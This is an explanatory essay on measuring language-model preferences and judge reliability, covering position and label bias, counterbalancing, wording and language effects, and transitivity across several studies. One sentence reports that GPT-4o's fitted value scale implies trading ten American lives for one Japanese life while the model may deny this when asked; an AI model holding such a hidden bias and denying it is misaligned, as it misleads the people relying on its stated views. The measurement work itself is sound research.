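A tester who sends the café query once in each order can get three results. The model may pick the same café both times, the first-listed café both times, or the second-listed café both times. If Copper Kettle wins in both orders, its position did not decide the choice. If the first-listed name wins twice, the model has picked each café once, and its answers depend more on position than on the café. Chance can produce any of these results when there is only one answer per order, so the tester still needs to repeat the query in each order.

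Position bias is a tendency to choose the option in one position, whether first or second. Zhu and Zhang trace the wide use of language models as judges to MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena in 2023. Early studies of these judges found that swapping the order of two answers could reverse the verdict.

### Separating preference from position

With repeats in both orders, the tester can estimate the preference and the position effect separately. The calculation uses log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), which is zero when p = 0.5 and has no upper or lower limit. Let z₁ be the log-odds of choosing Copper Kettle when it is first, and z₂ the log-odds of choosing it when it is second. Then

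v = (z₁ + z₂)/2 and b = (z₁ − z₂)/2,

where v is the preference for Copper Kettle and b is the pull towards the first position. A negative b means a pull towards the second position.

Suppose the model picks Copper Kettle with p = 0.9 when it is listed first and p = 0.6 when it is listed second. The log-odds are 2.20 and 0.41, so the preference v is 1.30 (their average) and the position effect b is 0.90 (half their difference). Without the position effect, the model would pick Copper Kettle 79% of the time. If it had no preference between the two names, it would pick the first one listed 71% of the time.

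Averaging the two probabilities gives 0.75, a little below 0.79. A stronger position effect makes this difference much larger. If v stayed at 1.30 but b rose to 5, the model would pick Copper Kettle 99.8% of the time when it was first and 2.4% when it was second. The average would then be 0.51, which almost hides the preference.

Testing one order gives only the sum v + b, so a log-odds of 2.20 could come from preference, position, or any mixture of the two. In *BayesJudge*, Zhang, Meng and colleagues (2026) prove this for judges that may also declare a tie. Their formulas divide by four instead of two because they add each effect to one option's score and subtract it from the other's, which doubles it in the log-odds. In a simulation with one unbiased judge and one that favoured the first position, they estimated biases of 0.01 and 1.40, which correspond to b = 0.02 and b = 2.80 here.

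If Copper Kettle wins all ten repeats in one order, the estimated log-odds is infinite. A common remedy is to add half a reply to each option's count, which gives ln(10.5/0.5) = 3.04. Zhang and colleagues instead estimate a single bias for each judge from many swapped pairs, so they need only one verdict per order. This assumes the bias is equally strong on every pair.

### Telling position from label

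In most prompts the first option is also option A. When the tester swaps the cafés, Copper Kettle moves from first to second and from A to B, so an ordinary swap measures the effects of position and label together. The tester can separate them with a two-by-two design, which combines both orders with both ways of assigning the letters.

Let b now be the pull towards the first position alone, and a the pull towards the letter A. The table gives the log-odds of choosing Copper Kettle in each presentation, with example values for v = 1.30, b = 0.20 and a = 0.70.

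| First line | Second line | Log-odds of Copper Kettle | Choice probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. Copper Kettle | B. Blue Door | v + b + a | 0.90 |
| A. Blue Door | B. Copper Kettle | v − b − a | 0.60 |
| B. Copper Kettle | A. Blue Door | v + b − a | 0.69 |
| B. Blue Door | A. Copper Kettle | v − b + a | 0.86 |

The top two rows are the ordinary swap, with the same probabilities as before. In the bottom two, Copper Kettle does better in second place with the letter A than in first place with the letter B, so the letter causes most of the effect. To calculate b, the tester adds the log-odds from the two rows where Copper Kettle is first, subtracts the other two and divides by four. The calculation for a is the same, with the rows grouped by letter.

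A list that starts with B is unusual and might itself change the model's choice. The tester can check this by calculating v separately from the top two rows and the bottom two. The two values should match if starting with B has no effect. Drawing random letters for each request takes fewer requests and prevents a bias towards one letter from always favouring the same café, but it does not measure how strong the label effect is.

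### Two identical options

A tester can also measure the bias directly by listing Copper Kettle twice, once as A and once as B. The model has no reason to prefer either, so v is zero and any reliable departure from an even split comes from the position or the letter. If the model answers "A" in 70% of repeats, the two effects add up to 0.85. Putting B on the first line in half the requests separates the effects. Foster's game with two equivalent actions was close to this control, and it showed a strong bias towards the first-listed action in one role.

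The result may not carry over to real choices. A model may notice the duplicate and refuse to choose, or default to "A" when it would not with two different names. The same bias also has less effect on a firm preference. A bias of 0.85 in log-odds raises the probability of choosing an option from 50% to 70%, but from 95% to only 98%.

### When a fixed letter looks like neutrality

Many studies put each option first in half the requests, then pool the answers. This method, called counterbalancing, stops position bias from favouring either option. *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias* shows that the method can also make a biased model look neutral.

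The study gave nine models 18 dilemmas in Korean, each a choice between two values, such as candour and care. No legal or safety rule decided the answer, and the two options were similar in length. Each model answered every dilemma 40 times, 20 with the options in each order, giving a single letter each time.

On one dilemma between fairness and the aggregate good, Claude Opus 4.8 answered "B" 20 times out of 20 in both orders, so its pooled share for each side was 0.50, as if it were undecided. Claude Fable 5 changed its letter when the options swapped places and chose the same side 93% of the time.

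Opus showed a position lock on this dilemma, meaning it gave the same letter whichever option that letter labelled. The study counted a dilemma as locked if the most common letter was the same in both orders. In the log-odds split, this happens when b is larger than v in absolute value.

The study also calculated extremity, the average of 2 × |P − 0.5| over the dilemmas, where P is the pooled share for one side. It is 0 if every dilemma splits evenly and 1 if the model always picks the same side in each dilemma.

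| Model | Extremity | Locked dilemmas out of 18 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.06 | 18 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.34 | 11 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.48 | 9 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.77 | 1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.78 | 4 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.79 | 3 |
| Grok-3 | 0.79 | 2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.80 | 1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.95 | 0 |

The three models with the lowest extremity have the most locked dilemmas, and the correlation between extremity and the number of locked dilemmas is −0.986 across all nine models. Most of this correlation is arithmetic, as the study acknowledges, because a locked dilemma has a share near 0.5 and adds almost nothing to the index. Comparisons within each model are more informative. Opus's extremity was 0.17 on its 11 locked dilemmas and 0.62 on the other seven, while Sonnet's was 0.09 on locked dilemmas and 0.87 on the rest. Both models chose fairly firmly where position did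 not dominate. These figures probably exaggerate the contrast, since a dilemma on which the model is nearly indifferent is more likely to be classed as locked by chance.

### How many locks to expect by chance

A dilemma can count as locked even if position has no effect. Suppose a model is indifferent and answers at random. In 20 replies, the probability of a ten-to-ten tie is 0.176. That leaves 0.412 for a majority of A and 0.412 for a majority of B. The probability that both orders have the same majority letter is

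2 × 0.412² = 0.339,

so about six of 18 dilemmas would look locked.

DeepSeek's 18 locks are far above this chance floor. Opus's 11 are also above it, with a probability of about 0.017 under random choice. Sonnet's nine have a probability of about 0.12, so the study treats its lock as undetermined. The floor applies to a model that is indifferent on every dilemma, and a model with firm preferences on most of them would show fewer false locks.

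Counting majorities also discards information. A model that answers "B" 11 times out of 20 in both orders is counted the same as one that answers "B" all 20 times in both, although a model answering at random would almost never give the same letter 40 times. The study suggests replacing the majority rule with an exact test of the letter counts for each dilemma.

### Clients, reasoning and refusals

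For the results in the table, the study ran each model through the program people typically use to reach it. For the Anthropic models, this was a command-line program for subscribers. The study then sent the dilemmas to Opus and Sonnet directly through the provider's interface, first without reasoning and then with it.

| Model | Measure | Original program | Direct, no reasoning | Direct, reasoning enabled |
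|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | Locked | 61% | 39% | 22% |
| Opus 4.8 | Extremity | 0.34 | 0.66 | 0.64 |
| Sonnet 5 | Locked | 50% | 28% | 17% |
| Sonnet 5 | Extremity | 0.48 | 0.79 | 0.67 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Locked | 100% | No usable answer | 22% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Extremity | 0.06 | No usable answer | 0.63 |

The same model can therefore look neutral or committed depending on how the tester accesses it. The evidence that reasoning causes the difference is weaker. The study reports in one place that the command-line program suppressed Opus's reasoning, but in another that reasoning was off in both of the first two conditions, where extremity rose most. After the tester enabled reasoning, Opus used it in only 127 of 720 requests. Its lock fell from seven dilemmas to four, and seven is already close to the chance floor. DeepSeek changed far more, but its program and reasoning allowance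 changed at the same time.

A further test raised the reasoning effort of a later model, Claude Opus 5, in five steps. The share of requests in which it reasoned rose from 0% to 21.8%, while the number of locked dilemmas stayed at zero or one. With so few locked dilemmas, the test provides little evidence about whether reasoning removes a lock.

Changing the program also changed which side the models chose. The four Anthropic models' shares moved by 0.17 to 0.31 on average between the command-line program and direct access, and Opus's majority reversed on four dilemmas. GPT-5.5's share moved by only 0.008 between its usual program and direct access, but by about 0.25 through a third program. A tester who compared only the first two might have concluded that GPT-5.5's choices didn't depend on the program.

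One possible cause is the system prompt, the instructions that a program sends to the model before the user's question. When a general system prompt for software agents was added to direct requests, Opus's shares moved by 0.17 and Sonnet's by 0.13. Part of these changes is probably ordinary variation between repeats, since each share is based on only 40 replies. The added prompt also did not reproduce the results from the command-line program, so the exact cause of that shift is still unknown.

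The system prompt had a clearer effect on refusals. In the main direct-access test, Opus refused 74 of 720 requests, typically because a single letter would misrepresent a judgement that depended on the situation. In a separate test, it refused 85 of 720 requests without the system prompt and none with it. It also refused no requests through the command-line program, so a tester using only that program would not have known that Opus sometimes objected to the question.

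The study's parser initially recorded refusals as choices. On one dilemma, Claude Haiku declined to choose in 26 of 39 replies, but the parser found a stray "A" or "B" in the text and recorded it as the answer. This created a false position lock, which disappeared with a stricter parser that accepted only replies beginning with one of the letters.

Translating the dilemmas into English shifted the eight models' answers by 0.15 to 0.26 on average and reversed each model's majority choice on two to six of them. Extremity rose from 0.66 to 0.82 for Opus but fell from 0.96 to 0.87 for GPT-5.5. Opus was less extreme than Haiku in both languages.

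The study turns its findings into a five-step check:

1. Measure every item in both orders.
2. Record whether the most common letter is the same in both.
3. Report the share of locked items beside every extremity figure.
4. Do not interpret a low extremity until the lock share, with its uncertainty, has been compared with the chance floor and a tolerance set in advance.
5. If the lock is substantial, report extremity for the unlocked items separately, without treating it as a replacement for the overall figure.

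With this check, a tester would not have described DeepSeek as neutral. The tester would still not know whether DeepSeek favours the letter B or the second position, because the study moved the letter and the position together. The study is also limited because its researchers wrote the dilemmas, chose the nine models for convenience, and took four of them from one company. They do not claim that the results with reasoning enabled show the models' true values.

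### Reversing what the labels mean

Labels can cause problems even when a model judges only one item at a time. Zhu and Zhang, for example, had a model judge whether partly shown solutions to arithmetic problems were correct. In some requests "A" meant correct and "B" incorrect, and in repeats they reversed the meanings. They then ranked four solutions to each problem by the probability the model gave to "correct".

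Reversing the labels tended to reverse the ranking. The median rank correlation was −0.632, where 1 means the same order and −1 the opposite order. The model answered "A" 734 times and "B" 760 times, so it did not simply favour one letter throughout.

The pull towards one letter differed between solutions. A constant pull would have shifted the log-odds of all four solutions equally and left their order unchanged. Zhu and Zhang calculated the pull with the same half-difference as b above and found a median of +0.53 for correct solutions and −0.25 for incorrect ones. The solutions often had nearly equal scores, so these differences were enough to reorder them, although the median probability changed by only 0.023.

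Zhu and Zhang corrected for the label effect by asking each question twice, with the label meanings swapped, and averaging the log-odds. This cancels any effect that is equal and opposite in the two versions, but not more complicated interactions between the labels and the text. In a second set of 1,496 pairs of requests, the label effect persisted, with a median of 0.31, but averaging removed it from the score. The rankings remained unstable because many solutions were nearly tied.

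### How often a swap changes the choice

Published rates of order inconsistency vary widely, partly because studies count different things. In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025) asked 13 models to compare six answers to each of 650 questions in pairs, in both orders. Six models of very different ability wrote the answers in the easy set, and one model wrote all six in the hard set. In *JEV versus LLMs*, Denney and DiGiuseppe (2026) used Jev, which returns probabilities instead of text, to compare survey answers in both orders.

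| Study | What counts as inconsistent | Results |
|---|---|---|
| Feng and colleagues | The winner changes, or one order gives a tie and the other a winner | Gemini 2.5 Pro: 7.2% easy, 25.0% hard. GPT-5 Chat: 14.3% easy, 43.6% hard |
| Denney and DiGiuseppe | The winner changes, with ties left out | Jev: 8.8% and 8.5% in two surveys |
| *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias* | The most common letter of 20 replies is the same in both orders | GPT-5.5: 0%. Opus 4.8: 61%. DeepSeek: 100% |

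These definitions can give very different results for the same model. In the example with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.6, single answers in the two orders disagree 42% of the time. Under the majority rule with 20 replies in each order, the pair would count as locked only about 13% of the time.

Feng and colleagues sent one request per order at the default temperature, so their rates combine position bias with random variation. They report that the average rate barely changed over ten runs, but this does not show that individual verdicts were stable. Because their test has 9,750 pairs, even a judge that tossed a coin for every verdict would have an inconsistency rate within about one percentage point of 50% in nearly every run.

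Some reported inconsistency rates are too high to come from random variation alone. If order has no effect, two verdicts drawn from three possible answers disagree at most two thirds of the time. On a sample of 1,120 pairs, the small model Llama3-8B-Instruct was inconsistent 76.2% of the time, so order must have affected its verdicts.

Human judgments in the same study were inconsistent between the two orders on 14.5% of easy pairs and 33.2% of hard ones. Different people judged each order, so these rates include ordinary disagreement between people and do not measure how easily order sways one person.

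As a baseline, Denney and DiGiuseppe sent 493 requests again without changes, and Jev picked a different winner only 1.4% of the time. The order of the options therefore probably accounts for most of the 8.8% and 8.5% change rates.

### How an even split hides inconsistent pairs

A model that picks the first-listed option 50% of the time can still have position bias, because a bias toward the first position on some pairs can cancel out a bias toward the second on others. Some testers nonetheless treat 50% as evidence of no bias. Suppose a tester sends 100 pairs in both orders. The model picks the same option in both orders on 60 pairs, the first-listed option both times on 20, and the second-listed option both times on 20. It has picked the first-listed option in 100 of 200 requests, but its choice changed with the order on 40% of the pairs.

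Denney and DiGiuseppe's two surveys show this on a smaller scale. In one, Jev judged which of two people knew more about how interest rates are set, and it leaned towards the second-listed answer by 0.036 on the probability scale. In the other, it judged who sounded less certain about what would happen if the US government failed to raise its debt ceiling. Its net lean was only 0.003, but the swap changed the winner almost as often as in the first survey.

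A tester also can't rely on a provider's description of the bias. TypeSafe, which makes Jev, says the model leans towards the first option, but on the interest-rate question it leaned towards the second.

### Close calls change most often

Denney and DiGiuseppe used Jev's probabilities to measure how the effect of order depends on the strength of a choice. The table covers 27,367 pairs from the interest-rate survey, excluding ties. Jev could also answer that the two statements were equal, so the winning option sometimes had a probability below one half.

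| Probability of the chosen option | Pairs | Winner changed after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.50 | 5,537 | 36.6% |
| 0.50 to 0.70 | 2,984 | 11.5% |
| 0.70 to 0.85 | 2,881 | 1.4% |
| 0.85 to 0.95 | 3,862 | 0.03% |
| Above 0.95 | 12,103 | 0% |

About 84% of the changes came from the lowest row, which holds a fifth of the pairs. A tester who chose mainly easy pairs could therefore find almost no order effect with the same model and question. The average pull towards the second position also shrank as confidence rose, from 0.072 in the second row to 0.008 in the fourth. A constant b would produce a smaller fall, so the bias itself may be weaker on clear choices. If so, a value of b measured on identical options would overstate the bias on most real pairs.

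The changed pairs had little effect on Jev's final ranking. Denney and DiGiuseppe compared each survey answer with about twenty others and combined the results into a scale. The scales from the two orders correlated at 0.982. A ranking can stay much the same when many choices between nearly equal answers change, but someone who relies on one particular pair doesn't benefit from that averaging.

Averaging the two orders can also correct overconfidence. Denney and DiGiuseppe compared models' probabilities with human judgements of the same pairs. With one request per pair, the average gap between stated probability and actual agreement was 0.145 for GPT-6 Luna and 0.071 for Jev. After averaging over both orders, the two models' gaps were level. If a model gives the first-listed answer a probability of 0.99 in both orders, each answer's average probability is 0.5, which better describes the model's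 uncertainty.

### Estimating a judge's errors without correct answers

When a model acts as a judge, swapping the order of the answers also gives a minimum for its error rate. Suppose one answer in each pair is better and the judge must choose one. If it picks a different answer after the swap, exactly one of its two verdicts is wrong. A judge that does this on 20% of pairs is therefore wrong in at least 10% of its verdicts. The true rate could be higher, because the judge may pick the worse answer in both orders.

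With some assumptions, the tester can turn this minimum into an estimate. Let e₁ be the chance of an error when the better answer is first, and e₂ the chance when it is second. If errors are independent and equally likely on every pair, then

P(first-listed wins both times) = (1 − e₁)e₂,

P(second-listed wins both times) = e₁(1 − e₂).

Suppose the first-listed answer wins both times on 15 of 100 pairs and the second-listed answer wins both times on five. The equations give e₁ = 0.06 and e₂ = 0.16, an average error rate of 11%. This calculation extends Birnbaum and Bahra's method of estimating error rates from mismatched choices by allowing the error rate to depend on position. The equations have a second solution, 0.84 and 0.94, so the tester must also assume that the judge is right more often than wrong.

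Swapping cannot reveal mistakes that the judge makes in both orders, for example because it always prefers the longer answer, so the estimate can be too low. If the judge picks the worse answer both times on ten of the 80 pairs where its verdict did not change, the true error rate is 20% rather than the estimated 11%.

Feng and colleagues apply the same reasoning to whole sets of answers. For each question, they find the smallest number of verdicts that would have to change for all 30 to fit a single ranking, with ties allowed. That number is a lower bound on the errors. For Gemini 2.5 Pro on the hard questions, it averaged 4.08, or 13.6% of the verdicts. Changes after a swap account for at least 3.75 of the 4.08, so contradictions between different pairs added at most 0.33.

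Across the 13 models, this count had a rank correlation of 0.88 with the error rate measured against correct answers. This makes it useful for comparing judges as different as these, though the correlation could arise because weak models are worse at everything. The correlation does not make the count a good estimate of any one judge's error rate.

Zhang and colleagues combine the swapped verdicts with human labels, without using an answer key. They tested this method on comparisons of written summaries by predicting the labels of people whose answers they had held back. Adding the model's verdicts raised accuracy from 43.7% to 65.3% on experts' labels but lowered it from 68.9% to 42.3% on crowdworkers' labels. The two groups evidently judged by different standards, and swapping the order cannot show which standard is correct. When a model chooses between café names, the same equations can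 estimate only how often it departs from its usual choice.

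## Changing the wording, language and form of the question

Swapping two café names should not change the model's choice, so any shift beyond the normal variation between repeated runs is a fault. Changes of wording are harder to judge because some of them should change the answer. The tester should decide what effect each change ought to have before reading the replies, because afterwards it is tempting to explain away an unexpected shift as a difference in meaning.

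### What each change should do

| Type of change | Original question | Changed question | Expected effect on Copper Kettle's share, p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant | Which name do you prefer for a café? | Which name do you like more for a café? | Stays at p |
| Reversing | Which name is better for a café? | Which name is worse for a café? | Becomes 1 − p |
| Relevant | Which name is better for a café? | Which name is better for a café with a red door? | May move, probably towards Copper Kettle |

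The tester scores a reversing change by recording the option the model did not pick. The recoded share should then equal p, and the tester compares it with the repeat baseline as for a swap.

Reversing the question can expose a fault that a paraphrase would miss. Suppose a model leans towards the name it met more often in training. It picks Copper Kettle as the better name 80% of the time, and a paraphrase gives the same result. When asked for the worse name, it also picks Copper Kettle 80% of the time, so the recoded share preferring Copper Kettle is 20% instead of the 80% that a consistent preference would give.

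A model can reasonably change its preference when the question changes in a relevant way. If it favours the name Blue Door just as strongly for a café with a red door, it may be ignoring the rest of the question.

Some paraphrases change the question without the tester noticing. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* used four prompts that were meant to be equivalent. One asks which of two jokes is funnier, while another tells the model that it is a comedian evaluating material for a stand-up show. A pun that works in print can fail on stage, so a model could reasonably choose a different joke under each prompt.

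### A political questionnaire in three languages

In *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Levy Yeyati, Ciappa and Onofri (2026) gave five models the Political Compass, a 62-statement questionnaire that places respondents on an economic and a social scale. The models rated each statement on a four-point scale from strong disagreement to strong agreement, so these were not pairwise queries. They received each statement in a separate request at a temperature of 0.5, and each model completed the questionnaire four times in English, Spanish and French.

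GPT-3.5, an old OpenAI model, scored 2.125 points further right on the economic scale in Spanish than in English when given the official versions of the statements. To check whether the official translation was responsible, Levy Yeyati and colleagues made new Spanish and French versions with the machine translator DeepL. To test the effect of wording, they also translated the statements in all three languages into German and back, which reworded 53 of the 62 English statements.

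| GPT-3.5's economic score | Official versions | New translations | Paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish minus English | +2.125 | +2.656 | −0.031 |
| French minus English | +4.781 | +5.625 | +2.594 |
| Spanish minus French | −2.656 | −2.969 | −2.625 |

Paraphrasing the statements eliminated the difference between Spanish and English and shrank the difference between French and English by about 2.2 points, but it barely changed the difference between Spanish and French. The simplest explanation is that rewording the English statements moved the English score to the right. Paraphrasing did move the English economic scores of four of the five models to the right, by 0.9 to 2.5 points. A tester with only one English version would have mistaken this sensitivity to wording for an effect of language.

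Variation between runs probably does not explain why the shift vanished, although the study does not rule it out. With the official versions, the difference between Spanish and English had a standard deviation of 0.98 points across the four runs. If the paraphrased versions varied as much, the drop of 2.16 points would be about three times its standard error. However, the paper's tables of run-to-run spread do not include the paraphrases. The paraphrased answers also came from separate sessions, so a change at the provider could have contributed to the drop.

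The evidence for differences between languages is better. Levy Yeyati and colleagues resampled the statements to see which differences depended on a few of them. Every difference whose 95% interval excluded zero was also more than twice its standard deviation across runs, and nearly all of them reappeared with the new translations. They also checked the official Spanish statements for changes in meaning before looking at any replies, and flagged ten. Leaving these out did not reverse any well-supported difference between Spanish and English.

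These shifts changed the models' order. Between English and either of the other languages, four or five of the ten pairs of models swapped places on each scale. Some of those pairs had nearly equal scores in English, such as GPT-4o and Mistral Large, which differed by 0.064 points on the social scale.

Levy Yeyati and colleagues, however, cite a study by Weeber, Ceron and Padó that found very few significant differences across five Western European languages. That study included only the six of fifteen models that passed a robustness check, so it may have excluded the models most sensitive to wording.

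### Different terms, answer formats and negative questions

*Same Judgment, Different Yes* asked eight models about up to 105 short moral stories in six languages. It separately varied the terms, the form of the question and the permitted answers, using questions such as "Was what Finn did wrong?"

Asking whether the act was right, rather than wrong, is a reversing change, so "no" to one question should match "yes" to the other. After converting the answers to the same scale, the study found that models judged an act to be wrong about 22 percentage points less often when the question used "wrong" than when it used "right". The models leaned towards "no" under both wordings in all 48 combinations of model and language. Averaging the results from the two wordings cancels this effect, much as averaging both orders cancels a bias towards the first option.

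Replacing one pair of terms with another, such as wrong/right with oppose/support, also changed the results. When the models answered with letters, the story scores from two pairs of terms had a median correlation of 0.82. The correlation was 0.72 when the terms stayed the same and the model changed, so the choice of terms mattered somewhat less than the choice of model. Some of the difference between terms may be legitimate, since a person can think an act is slightly wrong without opposing it.

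The answer format had a small effect on which stories the models condemned but a larger effect on how decisive they looked. Scores from free sentences and from letters had a median correlation of 0.92, but 81% of the free-sentence scores were at one end of the scale, compared with 57% of the letter scores, even when each letter score used only one order and one reply. The two formats could therefore lead a researcher to different conclusions about how strong a preference is.

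Negative questions caused the most trouble. A reply of "yes" to "Do you not agree with what Finn did?" can mean "Yes, I agree" or "Yes, that's right, I don't agree." In the study, the models were told to reply with a sentence starting with yes or no. The study then compared a fixed reading of that first word with another model's reading of the whole sentence. The two conflicted in 3.3% of replies to plain questions and 31.3% of replies to negative ones.

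The models' underlying judgements had changed little. Story scores based on the full sentences that followed negative questions correlated at 0.94 with those from free-sentence replies. A tester who counted only the first word would have reported a large change of opinion. Attaching each letter to a complete statement, such as "I support what Elsa did", largely avoids this problem.

The finding about negative questions doesn't need a repeat baseline, because it compares two readings of the same replies. The effect of changing "wrong" to "right" is harder to separate from repeat variation. When identical plain questions were sent three times, the free-sentence judgements split in 2.5% of cases. Changing the term altered 8% of free-sentence judgements. This suggests a real effect, but the two percentages cover different sets of prompts and count changes differently, so a tester can't subtract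 one from the other.

### Reworded and reordered answer scales

Surveys often ask people to choose from a scale instead of between two options. Kandlinger, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Give Consistent Opinions?*, tested 1,235 opinion questions with five rewordings of the answer scale, six orders of the options and four label formats. They used base and instruction-tuned versions of eight open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Base models are trained only to continue text, while instruction-tuned models are trained further to follow requests.

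The base models were unreliable and sometimes switched to the opposite side of a question when the scale changed. Instruction tuning reduced response variance by about half. When the options appeared in random order, the tuned models were more consistent if the options had no explicit labels. Kandlinger and colleagues attribute this to conflicts between a label and the option it stands for, which fits the label effects found in choices between two options.

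Some of the remaining variation may be reasonable. Changing "strongly agree" to "completely agree" should make little difference, but the rewordings also changed the number of options, and removing a middle option forces an undecided respondent to lean one way. The halved variance alone doesn't show whether the tuned models became less sensitive to the scale or simply more repeatable.

### Checking choices against dollar values

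A tester can also ask two different questions that should reveal the same preference. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) did this with prices. They gave six models a short description of a person's tastes, then asked about flights, apartments and hotel rooms.

One question asked for the most the person would pay for a single item. The other showed two items with their prices and asked how much the second price would have to change to make the person indifferent between them. A positive amount means the person prefers the second offer, because they would still accept it at a higher price. The sign therefore shows which offer the person would choose, even though the model does not pick a letter.

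Suppose room X costs $200 and room Y costs $260, and the model estimates that the person would pay up to $240 for X and $330 for Y. Buying X would leave the person $40 better off and buying Y $70 better off, so the second question should return +$30. In general, if v is the most the person would pay and c is the listed price, the answer should be

(v_Y − c_Y) − (v_X − c_X).

An answer of −$20 would mean that the person prefers X, which contradicts the two separate valuations.

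Ford and colleagues sent each question fifteen times and compared the averages, so their confidence intervals allow for variation between repeats. They found that the two methods conflicted in 20 to 42 of the 48 comparisons per model. If the methods agreed, about two or three would appear to conflict by chance. The methods clearly favoured opposite offers in only one to six comparisons per model, so most of the conflicts were over the size of the preference, not its direction.

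Qwen 3.6 27B had the fewest conflicts but was not the most consistent model. When Ford and colleagues fitted a single dollar value to each hotel room, Qwen's answers missed those values by about 45% of the average price, the largest error of the six models. Its replies to the same question probably varied so much that many real conflicts were hard to detect.

A model can give conflicting answers without being confused. A person with a budget of $300 might pay at most $300 for either of two rooms and still give up $40 to get the better one. The calculation assumes there is no such limit. Ford and colleagues also used only one wording for each type of question, so the conflict could come from those wordings as well as from the two ways of asking.

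### Transitivity and a single scale

Another check is whether choices across several pairs are transitive. If a model prefers X to Y and Y to Z, it should also prefer X to Z. A model that chooses at random breaks this rule for a quarter of all sets of three options on average, because two of the eight equally likely patterns of choices form a cycle.

*Utility Engineering*, by Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), is a prominent attempt to derive a single scale of value from such choices. It asked 23 models to choose between pairs drawn from 500 outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot and AI systems gaining the right to own property. An algorithm selected the most informative pairs. Each pair appeared in both orders, and the counts were pooled into one choice probability.

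Mazeika and colleagues then fitted a Thurstonian model, named after the psychologist L. L. Thurstone. It treats the value of each outcome as a random draw from a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ². The probability of choosing x over y is

P(x over y) = Φ((μ_x − μ_y) / √(σ_x² + σ_y²)),

where Φ converts a distance on the standard bell curve into a probability. Outcomes with higher means tend to win, and larger variances make the choice less certain. If the fitted values predict most of the choices, Mazeika and colleagues conclude that the model's preferences are coherent.

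The fit improved as models grew larger, and the probability of a cycle fell below 1% for the largest, compared with the 25% expected from random choice. The low rate depends partly on which outcomes were compared. According to Ford and colleagues, people violate transitivity mostly among options of nearly equal value, and a list that includes both parrots and property rights probably contains many easy comparisons.

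Transitivity can't show why the model ranks the options as it does. For example, a model that always picked the alphabetically first name would never produce a cycle. Pooling the two orders can hide a position lock, as described earlier. A good fit under one wording doesn't establish that another wording would produce the same scale.

Mazeika and colleagues offer some evidence from other kinds of question. When they asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted value more than 60% of the time. In another test, the fitted scale implied that GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, but they note that the same model may deny any such preference when asked directly.

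### When several orderings fit better

A single scale can fail to fit a set of rankings even when each ranking is coherent. For example, a tester might add a third name, Old Mill, and ask the café question in three wordings.

| Wording | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 1 | Copper Kettle, Blue Door, Old Mill |
| 2 | Blue Door, Old Mill, Copper Kettle |
| 3 | Old Mill, Copper Kettle, Blue Door |

In the pooled results, Copper Kettle beats Blue Door two times out of three, Blue Door beats Old Mill two times out of three, and Old Mill beats Copper Kettle two times out of three. These results form a cycle, although no single wording produces one. The pooled result also depends on which wordings the tester chooses, because adding two close paraphrases of the first wording would put Copper Kettle on top.

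*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* tested whether something like this happens in practice. It gave seven open-weight models four tasks: judging jokes, choosing whom a runaway car should hit, comparing city populations and comparing the half-lives of atoms. Each task had 50 items, and every pair appeared under four prompts and in both orders.

The study used a stricter rule than ordinary transitivity. If X beats Y 80% of the time and Y beats Z 70% of the time, X should beat Z at least 80% of the time. The study measured how far the models fell short of this on average and compared the result with the shortfall in data simulated from a single noisy scale. The real shortfall was larger for every model and task, even within one prompt and one order, so averaging over wordings can't fully explain it.

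The excess varied enormously. It was 0.0002 for Qwen 3.6 35B on city populations, which is detectable but far too small to matter, and 0.092 for OLMo 3 7B on the car dilemmas.

A shortfall under this rule also does not rule out the scale in *Utility Engineering*. The simulation gives every item the same amount of noise, whereas the Thurstonian model gives each outcome its own variance. If Z's value is very uncertain, X can beat Y almost every time and still beat Z only 60% of the time. A cycle in the majority choices is stronger evidence against that scale, because no set of variances can produce one. The study gives an example from GPT-OSS 20B, which chose to sacrifice a male athlete over a male executive, the executive over an old woman, and the old woman over the athlete.

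To explain the pattern, the study fitted a model in which each reply first selects one of up to five rankings at random and then chooses according to that ranking, with some noise. Under ranking k, the probability of choosing x over y is

α_k/2 + (1 − α_k) / (1 + exp(−(θ_x,k − θ_y,k))),

where θ is an item's score in that ranking and α_k is the chance of a pure coin flip. The overall probability is the average over the rankings, weighted by how often each one applies. This usually predicted held-out pairs at least as well as a single ranking, with the largest gains on the car dilemmas and half-lives.

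The evidence for several rankings is incomplete. In nine of the 28 combinations of model and task, a single ranking was enough. One of these was OLMo on half-lives, which had one of the larger excesses, so something other than a mixture of rankings must cause at least some of the inconsistency. The fit also pooled the four prompts and both orders, so some of the rankings may reflect different prompts. The study acknowledges that it has no independent check that the rankings are real, such as a link to what the models write when they reason.

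Whatever the cause, a tester who averages over prompt variants should publish the results for each wording beside the average. The average estimates how often an option wins across those particular prompts, but it may not describe the model's ranking under any one of them or predict what a user will see in a single reply.

### Whether a preference that moves is still a preference

Researchers disagree about what to conclude when a choice changes with the wording. One view is that the model has no preference and the measurement procedure creates the result. Levy Yeyati and colleagues come close to this view for political opinions. They conclude that a score describes the combination of model, language and questionnaire, not a political attribute of the model alone. Their strongest evidence is that a mechanical rewording of the English statements moved several models' scores about as far as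 some changes of language did. The conflicting dollar values also count against the idea that a model stores a single value and uses it to answer every question.

The other view is that the model has preferences that depend on context. *Same Judgment, Different Yes* supports this to some extent. It removed the judgements that the models shared and compared what remained. When the models answered with letters, a model's pattern in one language was closest to its own pattern in another language in 39 of 48 cases, compared with about five expected by chance. When they answered in free sentences, this was true in only 15 cases. Something specific to each model carries over between languages, although the answer format affects how clearly it shows.

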